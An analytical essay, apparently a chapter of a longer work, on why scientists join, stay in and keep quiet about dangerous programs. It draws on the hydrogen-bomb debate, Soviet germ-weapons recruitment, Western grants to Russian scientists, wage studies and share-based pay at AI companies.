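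Whether these objections were moral or technical matters for Oppenheimer's claim. He testified that the committee did not base its advice on lack of feasibility, and it had given the project a better than even chance of success within five years. But the members wrote that their reasons came "in large part from the technical nature of the super" and of the work it would require. That phrase covers both the weapon's unlimited power and the doubt about whether it would work, which only a full test could settle. To the extent that the advice rested on technical doubt, a better design would weaken it even if no one became less scrupulous.

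In a report printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that they could not finally resolve the question themselves. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue. Oppenheimer's committee, then in session, turned at once to the technical problems, and he testified that it never again questioned the policy. No one had a "technically sweet" idea until more than a year later, so the committee stopped arguing because the president had decided.

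### Bethe's refusal and return

In October 1949 Teller asked Bethe to return to Los Alamos full-time, and they visited Oppenheimer in Princeton. Bethe says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)* that he decided then not to take part, independently of anything Oppenheimer had said. Later that month he appeared before the advisory committee to discuss whether the bomb was feasible, and volunteered his opinion that the country should not build it. In early 1950 he criticised the program in print. When he defended the committee's advice at Los Alamos around April 1, he met "almost universal hostility" from a staff already working at high speed.

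That summer Bethe began working on the problem himself. He was curious about the answer, but according to his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he mainly hoped to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible. A proof would have applied to the Soviet Union as well, and he thought it would have made both countries safer than any weapon could. He was pleased when calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the existing design might not work. But a calculation meant to rule out a weapon can also show its builders what to change.

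In March 1951 Teller and Ulam wrote a report containing half of a new approach to the hydrogen bomb, and Teller found the other half within a month. The idea surprised Bethe about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists. In June the leading weapons physicists met in Princeton and agreed that it looked feasible. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, testified that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Within four days Dean committed the commission to a new plant, although he had no money budgeted for it. The first test, on November 1, 1952, destroyed a Pacific island with the force of ten million tons of TNT.

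Bethe endorsed the idea too, but the reason he gave had little to do with its elegance. "If thermonuclear weapons were possible, I felt that we should have that first," he testified in 1954. In 1982 he added that once it was clear how to build the bomb, the Russians could presumably build it too. He had hoped for a proof that neither side could build the bomb, and the discovery ended that hope and left him afraid that a rival would. He worked on the bomb to the best of his ability but still called its development "a calamity".

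His memory was not perfect. In the 1982 interview he said he had made the main presentation at Princeton, but in the article he published that year he said Teller had. His explanation of his motives is more reliable, because he gave it under oath within four years of the events and it was unflattering. Scientists on both sides of the quarrel could have criticized him for joining a weapons program in the hope that it would fail.

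### What the timing can show

| Date | Event | What the scientists did |
|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | Soviet atomic test | Teller and others soon called for an all-out effort |
| October 1949 | Request for advice | The committee advised against a crash program, and Bethe declined to join |
| January 1950 | Truman's order | The committee stopped questioning the policy |
| June 1950 | Start of the Korean War | Bethe began work that summer, hoping to prove the bomb impossible |
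| March–June 1951 | Teller–Ulam idea | Oppenheimer and Bethe backed development |

The 1951 idea came too late to explain the committee's silence in 1950, Bethe's start that summer or the enthusiasm he had met at Los Alamos in April. The Korean War cannot have been Ford's reason for joining either, since he was already driving to New Mexico when it broke out. Ford says he wanted to follow Wheeler, his mentor, and thought the world would be safer if the United States had the bomb before the Soviet Union did.

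The year 1950 is the closest thing to an experiment on Oppenheimer's claim, because the program had a frightening rival and a presidential order but no attractive design. Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett found that the calculations behind Teller's proposal were wrong. According to Bethe, the laboratory still put its full energy into preparing a test for Teller, and the number of theoreticians rose from 22 to 35 during the year. People were evidently willing to work on a hydrogen bomb that was not technically sweet.

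Dean remembered it differently, testifying that there was enthusiasm right through the program "for the first time" after the Princeton meeting in June 1951. Bethe was defending Los Alamos against the charge that it had dragged its feet, so he had reason to stress how keen the staff had been. Dean saw the program from Washington, where the advisers and officials had been quarrelling. Both could be right if the staff were keen from the start and the new idea won over the people above them. The evidence from 1950 also doesn't rule out curiosity altogether, because an unsolved problem can be more absorbing than a solved one. Ulam, for instance, took up his calculations on his own initiative.

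The dates are least helpful for 1951, the year that matters most to Oppenheimer's claim, because the new idea at once made the work more attractive and both an American and a Soviet bomb more likely. Separating these effects would require a case where physicists found an elegant design for a weapon that no rival could build.

Oppenheimer gave more than one reason for changing his position. He called the 1949 program "a tortured thing" and said the 1951 version was so sweet that nobody could argue with it on technical grounds. But he also gave Bethe's reason, saying that if his committee had known in 1949 what it learned later, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. He was also answering a charge that he had obstructed the bomb, so he had an interest in presenting his change of position as a response to better physics. He conceded that some former colleagues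 might disagree that a better design would have changed their advice.

### Curiosity as a reason not to stop

Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, asked whether Oppenheimer had become more worried about the hydrogen bomb as it became more practicable. Oppenheimer said he had become less worried about developing it. Once he knew how the bomb could be built, he thought "one had to at least make the thing". For him, the remaining question was what to do with the bomb once the country had it.

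His own testimony shows the weakness of that order. He said his moral objection had formed when he realised that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. He drew a sharp distinction in principle between developing a weapon and using it, but added that "in fact we have not made it." If he was right, scientists who wait for technical success before arguing will usually be too late. The Chicago scientists who asked for a demonstration in the summer of 1945 had waited until the bomb was almost ready, and they did not get one.

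Curiosity also explains less about why people stayed at Los Alamos than Rotblat's colleagues suggested. Oppenheimer recalled that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up the bomb than between Germany's surrender and Hiroshima, because people were "frantic to have the job done". The test of July 16, 1945, answered the main question, whether the theory worked. Someone who had stayed only to see the result could have left then, but members of the laboratory went on to Tinian, in the Pacific, to assemble the bombs for use. The wish to finish a job, which Bridger documents from Victor Weisskopf's memoir, better fits the three weeks between the test and Hiroshima.

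Some physicists defended curiosity on principle. Bridger quotes Ulam's view that it was not immoral "to try to calculate physical phenomena", since even the purest mathematics can have terrible consequences. She points out that Ulam's task was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, so he knew exactly what the answer was for. Teller said, "I am afraid of ignorance." Bethe replied that he would have been happy if they had remained ignorant. They disagreed about whether some knowledge does more harm than good, and a scientist can be very curious and still side with Bethe.

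### What scientists give up for interesting work

Testimony cannot show how strong the motive is compared with others, but job offers can give some idea. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers, including those they had turned down. He compared offers made to the same person because employers tend to offer the best researchers both more money and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two when offers are compared across researchers.

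Suppose, with invented figures, that a sought-after biologist can earn $90,000 in a job that allows publication or $110,000 in one that does not. The biologist would have to give up $20,000 for the freedom to publish. If a weaker candidate's only offer is $70,000 without publication, the average pay across the three offers is $90,000 both with and without publication, so comparing averages would not reveal that cost.

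Comparing offers in this way, Stern found that jobs allowing scientists to publish paid roughly a quarter less. The discount appeared only when he adjusted for differences between individuals. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach qualified the result in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), a survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Most preferred an industrial job that let them publish, but they varied widely in how much extra pay they said they would need in exchange for giving this up. Their answers were about hypothetical jobs, unlike the real offers Stern compared.

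Neither study measured curiosity directly. Publications also build a reputation, which can lead to better pay later, so a biologist motivated only by ambition might accept the same lower salary. A preference for open science also makes it harder for a secret weapons laboratory to keep researchers, as the departures from Los Alamos in 1946 showed. A dangerous program can benefit from this preference only if it lets its researchers publish, or offers problems and colleagues good enough to make up for the secrecy.

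### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, is the person in AI most closely associated with Oppenheimer's phrase. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a November 2015 New Yorker article, Raffi Khatchadourian reported that Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

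In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told Cade Metz of the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. Metz wrote that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, but no longer did. Until recently, Hinton had believed that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. When he entered the field in the 1970s, the danger was remote, so he didn't need to justify his curiosity. His 2015 remark is stronger evidence, because by then he expected serious harm and carried on. But he expected that harm to come from political misuse, and he still thought that machines able to take control were decades away.

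When he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, Hinton said that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. He did not feel guilty, but he worried that the result might be systems that are more intelligent than people and eventually take control. Hinton and Bethe both changed course when they learned that a technology was closer than they had thought. Bethe concluded that his country had to build the bomb before the Soviet Union did, while Hinton quit his job so that he could speak freely about the danger.

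## Pay, equity and research funding

The biologists in Scott Stern's survey were choosing among well-paid jobs, but after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many weapons scientists had trouble getting any salary. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, describes reports of nuclear physicists going on hunger strike or looking for work as tram operators. Western governments feared that weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so they began paying the scientists to do peaceful research. The results are the best available evidence on how much money affects what weapons scientists agree to do.

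### The survey of Russian scientists

Grant programs have tried to keep weapons expertise from spreading, but Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber wrote in a memo for PONARS Eurasia that they had "seen no evidence that these programs are effective". To look for such evidence, they surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists in 2003. One-fifth said they would consider a one-year job in their profession in Iraq, Iran, Syria or North Korea, according to both Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) and a White House review of the grants, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* (2004).

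The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a lecture in which Ball gave more detail. The respondents worked at twenty institutes. Half of them had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. Among those with a Western grant, 12 percent were willing to work in one of the four countries, compared with 25 percent of the others, and Ball concluded that "the programs work."

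The survey probably overstates how many scientists would have knowingly helped a foreign weapons program, because the question was about a job in the scientist's own profession, not about weapons. A chemist who would teach in Damascus for a year might refuse to make nerve gas there, and many people who would consider a job never take one. But the Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, so they missed many of the people whose departure Western governments feared most.

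Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing than the rest. This counts against the idea that weapons work attracts people who will work for anybody, although many of these scientists had not knowingly chosen weapons work. Smithson (1999), in *Toxic Archipelago*, a study of the Soviet chemical and germ-weapons institutes, reports that recruiters approached top graduates with talk of high-level science and further study at the best universities. Many recruits started with little or no idea of what the institutes did.

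### What the grants paid for

The largest program was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to establish in 1992 and which made its first grants in 1994. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how teams of scientists proposed civilian projects, such as developing a cancer drug or making reactors safer, and the center paid them for the days they worked, directly into their personal bank accounts. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4.

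The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) reports that the center awarded $836.5 million in grants, supporting more than 70,000 former weapons scientists. That is about $12,000 per scientist over the life of the program, and the money also had to cover equipment, travel and overheads. According to Smithson, the center recommended spending about half of a project's budget on salaries. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the center.

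Scientists needed persistence to get a grant. Their own government had to approve the proposal first, and staff at the germ-weapons institutes also needed approval from Biopreparat, the organisation that had run the Soviet program. The center's staff then helped them rewrite the proposal and find foreign collaborators, and the funding governments reviewed it too. American officials checked, among other things, whether intelligence agencies believed the applicants were still working on weapons. Some scientists told Smithson that the process took up to three years for two-year projects. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal.

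### Why grant holders may have differed to begin with

The scientists who got through this process had governments willing to let them work with foreigners, institutes willing to admit auditors, and often collaborators in the West. They were therefore not a random sample of Russian scientists, and they had less reason to consider a job in North Korea even before the first payment arrived.

An example with invented figures shows how the survey's results could arise entirely from who received grants. Suppose that 8 percent of well-connected scientists and 29 percent of isolated ones would consider working in one of the four countries, whether or not they hold grants. If 80 percent of grant holders are well connected but only 20 percent of the others are, about 12 percent of grant holders and 25 percent of the others will say yes, as in the survey.

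Ball had an answer to part of this objection. Scientists with a Western grant were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, even though both groups had shown they could win funding. But winning a Western grant took foreign contacts as well as ability. Besides salaries, the American grants paid for senior scientists to attend conferences abroad, so even if the grants did make scientists less willing to go, the contact abroad could have mattered as much as the money.

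A better comparison would be with the scientists who applied for a Western grant and failed, since they had also wanted one. They made up only about 72 of the 602 respondents, and the Wilson Center summary combines them with the people who never applied. If a quarter of the unsuccessful applicants had been willing to go, the margin of error would have been about ten percentage points either way, nearly as large as the gap Ball wanted to explain. They also differed from grant holders, at least in that reviewers had rejected their proposals.

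The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. If the two groups are equal in size, 12 and 25 percent should average to 18.5 percent, but the lecture summary gives 21. Weighting or missing answers might explain the difference. With about 300 people in each group, a 13-point gap would still rarely occur by chance.

Grant recipients may also have been less candid than other respondents. According to the White House review, the State Department office in charge of the American grants had commissioned the survey. A scientist who lived partly on American money had an obvious reason not to say in an American survey that he might go to Iran. The grants paid about five times the average daily wage, so they plausibly had some real effect, but it could be much smaller than 13 points.

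### What reviewers criticised

GAO found that three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 spent four and a half months or less on them, and some only a few days. The agreements gave auditors no right to know what the scientists did for the rest of the year. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) had already reported that ISTC officials agreed the grants did not necessarily support everyone full-time.

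Two well-known whistleblowers from the Soviet programs had more serious complaints. Ken Alibek, a former senior official at Biopreparat, told Smithson that he had seen a list of its scientists' proposals in 1995, and that about half involved research they had already done in whole or in part. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked on chemical weapons, thought that institute directors could take most of a grant and spend it on new poisons. American officials replied that paying for old work again could be justified because it brought secret results into the open. The center's auditors found only small problems, such as payments to cleaning staff, and scientists seemed to spend more time on their projects than the budgets paid for.

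The strongest criticism concerned a parallel program run by the US Energy Department. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 projects that had paid about 6,450 people, and found that more than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 972 were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union ended. According to Bellona (2008), an environmental organisation that reported on the audit, people without weapons experience received about $10 million, or 40 percent of what the projects paid their staff.

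Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise have moved to the West. The program was meant to stop weapons experts from going to Iran, but it was partly keeping scientists who had never built a weapon from moving to the United States. It also helped the institutes survive, which is a problem if the aim is to reduce the number of people with dangerous skills.

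### What the scientists did

The mass departure that governments feared did not happen. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), Iran offered germ-weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month in the late 1990s, when senior researchers earned about $100 and often did not receive even that. Most of the scientists refused. Russian scientists told the New York Times that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. Other foreign employers may have hired people who stayed in Russia and worked by e-mail, so the total number who took foreign work is unknown.

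The ISTC paid these scientists only about $400 to $700 a month, but it did not need to match the Iranian offer. Suppose a biologist would need an extra $4,500 a month to leave her family and work in Tehran. If she earns $100 a month at home, an offer of $5,000 would gain her $4,900, so she goes. A $500 grant on top of her salary reduces that gain to $4,400, so she stays. A small grant can therefore change a close decision, but it may have made no difference for most of the scientists who refused.

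Their refusals can't be attributed to conscience alone, because few Russians wanted to live far from family and friends in an unfamiliar country, even for much more money. Some who did go may not have seen any moral question. Smithson's interviewees knew of colleagues who had gone to Iran to teach or do AIDS research, and were convinced these colleagues did not realise the Iranians wanted them for weapons work.

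Money had a larger effect on whether people stayed in weapons research at all. Schweitzer (2000) writes in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Between 1990 and 1999, the staff of Vector, the Siberian virus laboratory, fell from 4,000 to 2,000, and the staff of Moscow's main poison-gas institute fell from 3,500 to 1,500. These figures include dismissals as well as resignations, so they do not show how many people chose to leave. An institute in St Petersburg that had lost more than half of its 500 employees rehired 100 in 1998 and 1999 because of grants from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC).

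### The price of disliked work

Most people considering a job at a dangerous program are not desperate, as the Russian scientists were, so wage studies in rich countries are closer to their situation. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank reported asking graduating students at Cornell University to choose between similar jobs at employers with different reputations. Nearly nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and on average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to switch. The jobs were hypothetical, and students with debts might settle for less if they had a real offer.

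Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber combined surveys, laboratory experiments and labour-market data in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020). They found that jobs people regard as immoral tend to pay more, and that the people least concerned about acting morally tend to take them. The second finding helps explain the first, because an employer whom many people avoid has to pay more to attract enough applicants.

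In a hypothetical group of 100 equally able researchers who could all earn the same salary elsewhere, the first would join a disliked program for an extra $1,000 a year, the second for $2,000, and so on up to $100,000.

| Extra pay offered | Researchers willing to join | Average extra pay they would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 20 | $10,500 |
| $40,000 | 40 | $20,500 |
| $80,000 | 80 | $40,500 |

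The average across all 100 researchers is $50,500. A program that needs 20 people and pays no more than it must will hire the 20 who mind the work least, and their average is about a fifth of that. If those 20 later vote on whether to stop the work, the result is weak evidence of what the other 80 think.

The best-paid program does not necessarily have the least scrupulous staff. If the employer offers $80,000 for the same 20 jobs, 80 people apply and it can choose among them. If scruples are unrelated to its other hiring criteria, the 20 people it hires will have needed an average of $40,500 to join, nearly four times as much as the staff of the program that offered $20,000. High pay combined with selective hiring brings in more people with doubts, and the pay then gives them a reason to keep working despite those doubts.

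People also mind a job less if they think it is safe. Two researchers may care equally about human life, but if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent, only the second is likely to ask for much extra pay. So the premium attracts optimists as well as people with few scruples. Some researchers would accept less money to work at the lab they consider most careful, so their premium is negative. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The theory of disliked work does not describe them well, because they thought the work was good.

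### Pay and shares at AI labs

The sums at AI companies are far larger than any in these studies. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a small number of senior people could get such terms. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta within weeks, and one of them, Lucas Beyer, publicly denied receiving $100 million.

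Even if every figure in that dispute were accurate, the figures would mainly show what it costs to move a researcher between labs. Someone who leaves OpenAI for Meta is still doing capability work. The bidding also makes it more expensive to leave the field, because a university or a small safety organisation cannot match the offers. The jobs these researchers turned down outside the large labs would be better evidence of whether money draws people into the work.

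Much of the pay comes as shares, which usually vest over several years. While a company is private, employees can sell shares only when it allows a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion worth to investors. Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and that its value then fell closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so at a value of $1 trillion, each 1 percent of the company owned by staff is worth about $2 million per employee on average, although early employees normally hold much more than recent ones.

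Staff who own those shares have a large financial interest in a technology that, according to their own company's prospectus, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Many early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. An employee who plans to give the money away has as strong a financial reason to stay as one who plans to buy a house, and may find staying easier to justify.

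### Joining, staying and keeping quiet

Money could bring researchers in, keep them in or keep them quiet, and the evidence for each would differ. In an invented example, an employee receives $1.2 million in shares once a year and has come to dislike the work so much that he would pay $150,000 to avoid a month of it. Two months before the shares vest, he would pay $300,000 to avoid the remaining work, but staying earns him $1.2 million, so he stays. The day after they vest, he would have to work another year for the next $1.2 million, and he would pay $1.8 million to avoid that year, so he resigns.

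If the researcher instead received $100,000 in shares every month, he would leave at once, because that would not be enough to make him stay another month. Annual vesting keeps him longer for the same total pay. If shares keep people from leaving, resignations should cluster just after vesting dates. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic shortly before his shares were due, which doesn't fit this pattern, but he is only one case.

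Resignations might also rise after a listing because people who can finally sell their shares are rich enough to retire. A fall in the share price helps to distinguish the two explanations. In the example, the employee with six months to wait stays because his shares are worth $1.2 million, more than the $900,000 that waiting costs him. If the price fell in proportion to a drop in Anthropic's value from $1.76 trillion to $1 trillion, the shares would be worth about $680,000 and he would leave. Someone who was only waiting until he could afford to retire would have to work longer. A researcher with access to Anthropic's personnel records, which outsiders don't have, could compare employees in similar jobs whose vesting dates happened to fall before and after the drop.

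The effect of money on silence is harder to study because many people have nothing critical to say. A company can tie money to silence directly, as OpenAI did with exit agreements that put former employees' vested shares at risk. Shares can also discourage criticism without any agreement, since the owner loses money if the criticism hurts the company. A useful study would compare former employees who still hold their shares with those who have sold them. If those who sold criticise the company more often, money may be the reason, but people who have lost faith in a company are also more likely to sell.

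A better test would follow the same people and check whether they start to speak out once their money is safe. A delay in speaking out is weak evidence that money kept someone quiet, because some people, like Shaya Zarkesh, keep changing their minds after they leave. People without shares can also stay silent, as some of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos did because they feared for their careers.

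## Secrecy, gradual commitment and laboratory culture

Shares and career worries affect people who are deciding whether to stay. Many people in dangerous programs never face that decision clearly, because their employers tell them little, the work changes in small steps, and their colleagues treat it as normal. They can end up doing work they would have turned down if a recruiter had described it at the start. Nearly all the evidence is testimony, and the few available figures are mostly staff counts.

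### Oak Ridge

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, when Bill Wilcox asked in a job interview what he would be working on, he was told, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" Wilcox took the job, which was at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium for the atomic bomb.

Compartmentalization was practical at Oak Ridge because workers could do many of the jobs without knowing their purpose. The young women who ran the calutrons, the machines that separated the uranium, watched dials and adjusted knobs. One of them, Dorothy Wilkinson, took the job straight out of high school because her brother had died at Pearl Harbor and she wanted to help the war effort. We can't infer from this whether she would have agreed to help make an atomic bomb.

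Some people at Oak Ridge knew or guessed that they were working on a bomb. John Shacter, a chemical engineer who had emigrated from Austria after Hitler came to power, recalled working day and night because he believed that whoever got the bomb first would win the war.

The army wanted secrecy mainly to keep the bomb from its enemies, but secrecy could also have kept people at work who would otherwise have refused. If it did, we would expect some of them to have been appalled when they learned about the bomb in August 1945. Herman Snyder, a soldier assigned to the site, remembered being "elated" and said that all of Oak Ridge celebrated. The celebrations make it doubtful that the army needed secrecy to staff the plants, but they do not show what people would have chosen in 1943, because the news also meant that the war might soon end.

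### Biopreparat

A biologist who designs experiments needs to know more than a calutron operator, and will eventually suspect what the results are for. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, told its scientists the truth in stages. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) describes these stages, drawing on visits to 16 Soviet facilities and interviews with more than 100 of the program's scientists.

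Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, such as studying how bacteria cause disease. They found it odd that they were not supposed to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and they noticed unusual security at nearby buildings. Many suspected a military purpose but did not dare say so. The program then gave the most able of them access to its secrets, one level at a time.

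| Stage | What the scientist learned |
|---|---|
| Entry | The job was research, with no mention of weapons |
| Second level | The results would serve only to defend against an aggressive American program |
| Third level | The work was offensive |
| Fourth level | Details of particular weapons projects and some of the links between them |

Scientists signed secrecy papers at every level, and few learned everything that went on in their own institute. The explanation that the work was defensive did not reassure everyone, and one scientist threw up within minutes of reaching the second level.

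Sergei Popov and his wife Taissia, both scientists, moved to Vector, the virus laboratory in Siberia, because its assistant scientific director, Lev Sandakhchiev, had promised them attractive research. Popov recalled that nobody mentioned weapons and that he and Taissia were completely naive.

In 1975, when he was 38, Vladimir Pasechnik got the chance to run his own institute in Leningrad, his native city. The Spectator (1993) calls this an unusual honour even for an accomplished scientist whose father had died a war hero. The institute's official purpose was to develop vaccines and new ways to protect crops. According to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, Pasechnik realised only after his laboratory was running that he had joined a biological weapons programme. He stayed until October 1989, when he defected to Britain.

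Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, knew more from the start. The government recruited him when he finished medical school, and he rose in military rank while earning a doctorate in microbiology (Los Angeles Times, 2007). He had sworn a physician's oath to do no harm. In his memoir *Biohazard* (reviewed by Max Perutz in The New York Review of Books), he says he knew that people could use his results to kill, and that he "couldn't figure out how to reconcile this knowledge with the pleasure" he took in research.

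Top scientists had good pay, awards, special holiday resorts and access to shops closed to ordinary citizens. They lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and only a handful could travel abroad. Anyone who quit would have lost much more than a salary. Smithson, citing Popov, writes that many scientists had moral objections but felt they could not quit without extreme consequences.

Alibek tells of Markin, an engineer for the KGB, the Soviet security service, who asked to retire to his mother's collective farm. The local KGB commander complained about having to watch him as well as the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Some time later, Alibek's superior gleefully reported that Markin had gone swimming after drinking and had not come back. Alibek never found out whether Markin was murdered, but a rumour of it would have been enough to discourage others from leaving.

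One way the stages could have kept scientists in the program is by making each step seem small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working on a weapon would bother a biologist by 12 units and turning down the job would bother her by 5. She would refuse if the recruiter described the work honestly. But if she learns the truth in three steps of 4 units each, and compares each step only with what she has already accepted, she never refuses, because each step bothers her less than refusing would.

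She might also see the full 12 units clearly and stay because leaving has become harder. By the time she knows everything, she has signed the secrecy papers, moved to a closed city and heard about Markin, so she might lose 15 units by leaving. If the borders opened, she would go, whereas a colleague who had got used to the work would stay. Pasechnik, who defected on a trip to France, seems closer to the biologist who wants to leave and can't, though his 14 years as director are consistent with both explanations.

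### The belief that America was cheating

The Soviet authorities told their scientists that the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons was a cover for a continuing American program. American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet leaders' own suspicions. By one account, a Soviet general working as a double agent passed Moscow false reports of a secret American program, and Soviet leaders stepped up their work at about the same time, in January 1973.

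Alibek later inferred that the most senior officials must have known better, because Soviet intelligence had never produced any real evidence. He thinks they kept the story going to give the scientists a sense of urgency. "We were the victims of our own gullibility," he writes. But he was not among the leaders who would have had to know.

His own belief seems to have been strong. When American and British inspectors were coming, he worked hard to hide the program, and he told PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* that he did so as a strong supporter who considered it his major responsibility. He knew from his own work how a country could run a secret program behind a treaty, so he could easily imagine the Americans doing the same.

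He was able to check in December 1991, when he joined a delegation to suspected weapons sites in the United States. His superior, General Yuri Kalinin, told him to come back with evidence "whatever you see there", but he found none. He gradually resigned his posts and reached the United States in 1992.

Alibek could have left because he had learned that the Americans were not cheating, or because his employer was about to disappear. If the first explanation is right, he changed his behaviour when his reason for the work was gone, which most of the physicists at Los Alamos did not do after Germany's surrender. But the Soviet Union collapsed in the same month as his visit. Perutz suggests an earlier turning point, in January 1991, when inspectors found clear evidence of the Soviet program and Alibek seems to have realised that it could no longer be hidden.

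Both men told their stories after defecting, when they had good reason to stress how their government had deceived them. According to The Guardian (2001), British officials were at first cautious about Pasechnik's information, which Alibek later confirmed. Perutz writes in an exchange of letters (Guillemin and Perutz, 2001) that he wondered whether Alibek had exaggerated the size of the program, but British officials told him it was even larger than the book says.

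These checks support the defectors' claims about the program, but not about their own state of mind. Smithson's interviews are better evidence of state of mind because so many scientists described taking an ordinary research job and learning the rest later. But these scientists also had a reason to appear innocent, since many former germ scientists depended on Western grants by the late 1990s.

### Gusterson at Livermore

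Everyone who joined the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory knew that it designed nuclear weapons, and anyone could resign without fearing the secret police. If people there came to find the work normal, deception and terror cannot explain it. This makes Livermore a better guide to AI companies than Biopreparat.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco. In the interview *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), he says that he once debated a Livermore weapons designer at a high school and was shocked to find that he liked the man. He began his fieldwork in Livermore in 1987 and published the results in 1996 as *Nuclear Rites*.

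Gusterson had no security clearance and could enter little of the laboratory besides its cafeteria, so he studied the staff from outside, as his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* describes. He shared houses with three employees in turn, went to church nearly every Sunday, and joined the laboratory's baseball and basketball teams. His first contact spent three hours telling Gusterson his life story, then named five colleagues, who introduced him to others. He soon had dozens of scientists to interview. But such introductions favour people with many friends at work, and scientists who were unhappy there may have been harder to reach.

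Gusterson expected the weapons scientists to be right-wing Republicans, but most of those he got to know were liberals, and some had protested against the Vietnam War or been active in the civil rights movement. About 70 percent were active Christians, mostly in moderate denominations, though MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* gives the share as three-quarters. These figures describe the people he met, not a random sample. Churchgoing was also common in America at the time, so the high share of Christians does not suggest that religion drew people to the laboratory. The presence of so many liberals does count against the idea that only a particular political type will design such weapons.

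Few of Gusterson's subjects said they had wanted to build bombs. They talked about teamwork, lasers, supercomputers and not having to wear a tie. MIT News reports that many wanted to avoid the grant applications and tenure battles of universities and the restrictions of industry. A professor who had trained several of them told Gusterson that his kinder students went to the weapons laboratories, while the most competitive became professors.

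### How the laboratory made the work normal

A new designer served an apprenticeship that ended when he got a nuclear test of his own. In an interview with Caldicott (2012), a physician who campaigns against nuclear weapons, Gusterson explains that designers competed with proposals for new weapons, and review committees accepted only a few. By the late 1980s the United States was carrying out about eighteen tests a year, at up to $50 million each. Designers worked 70 or 80 hours a week as a test approached, and some slept in their offices. They formed close bonds with the chemists, engineers and machinists on their teams and often felt a letdown after the test.

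Gusterson thinks the tests also changed what designers believed. When a bomb exploded with the force they had predicted, they felt that they controlled the weapons. He calls a test a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. But a successful prediction shows only that the designer understood the physics, not that governments will stay calm in a crisis, as deterrence requires.

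Not every scientist gained confidence from watching the tests. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book by Paul Loeb, describes three scientists who had watched bombs explode above ground. One was simply impressed. Another found it stunning but had a heavy feeling and lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, wet himself, and eventually stopped working on such weapons. By the 1980s tests took place underground, and a designer saw little more than needles moving on instruments. Younger staff therefore never had the experience that drove him out, though one resignation is not enough to tell how many of them would have left if they had.

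The laboratory staff also used language that distanced them from death. They called a bomb a "device" and described its victims as "carbonized". Gusterson suspects that their many metaphors of birth were a way of saying that their work was really about life. The scientists told him that people describe any creative work in terms of birth, and he cannot rule that out.

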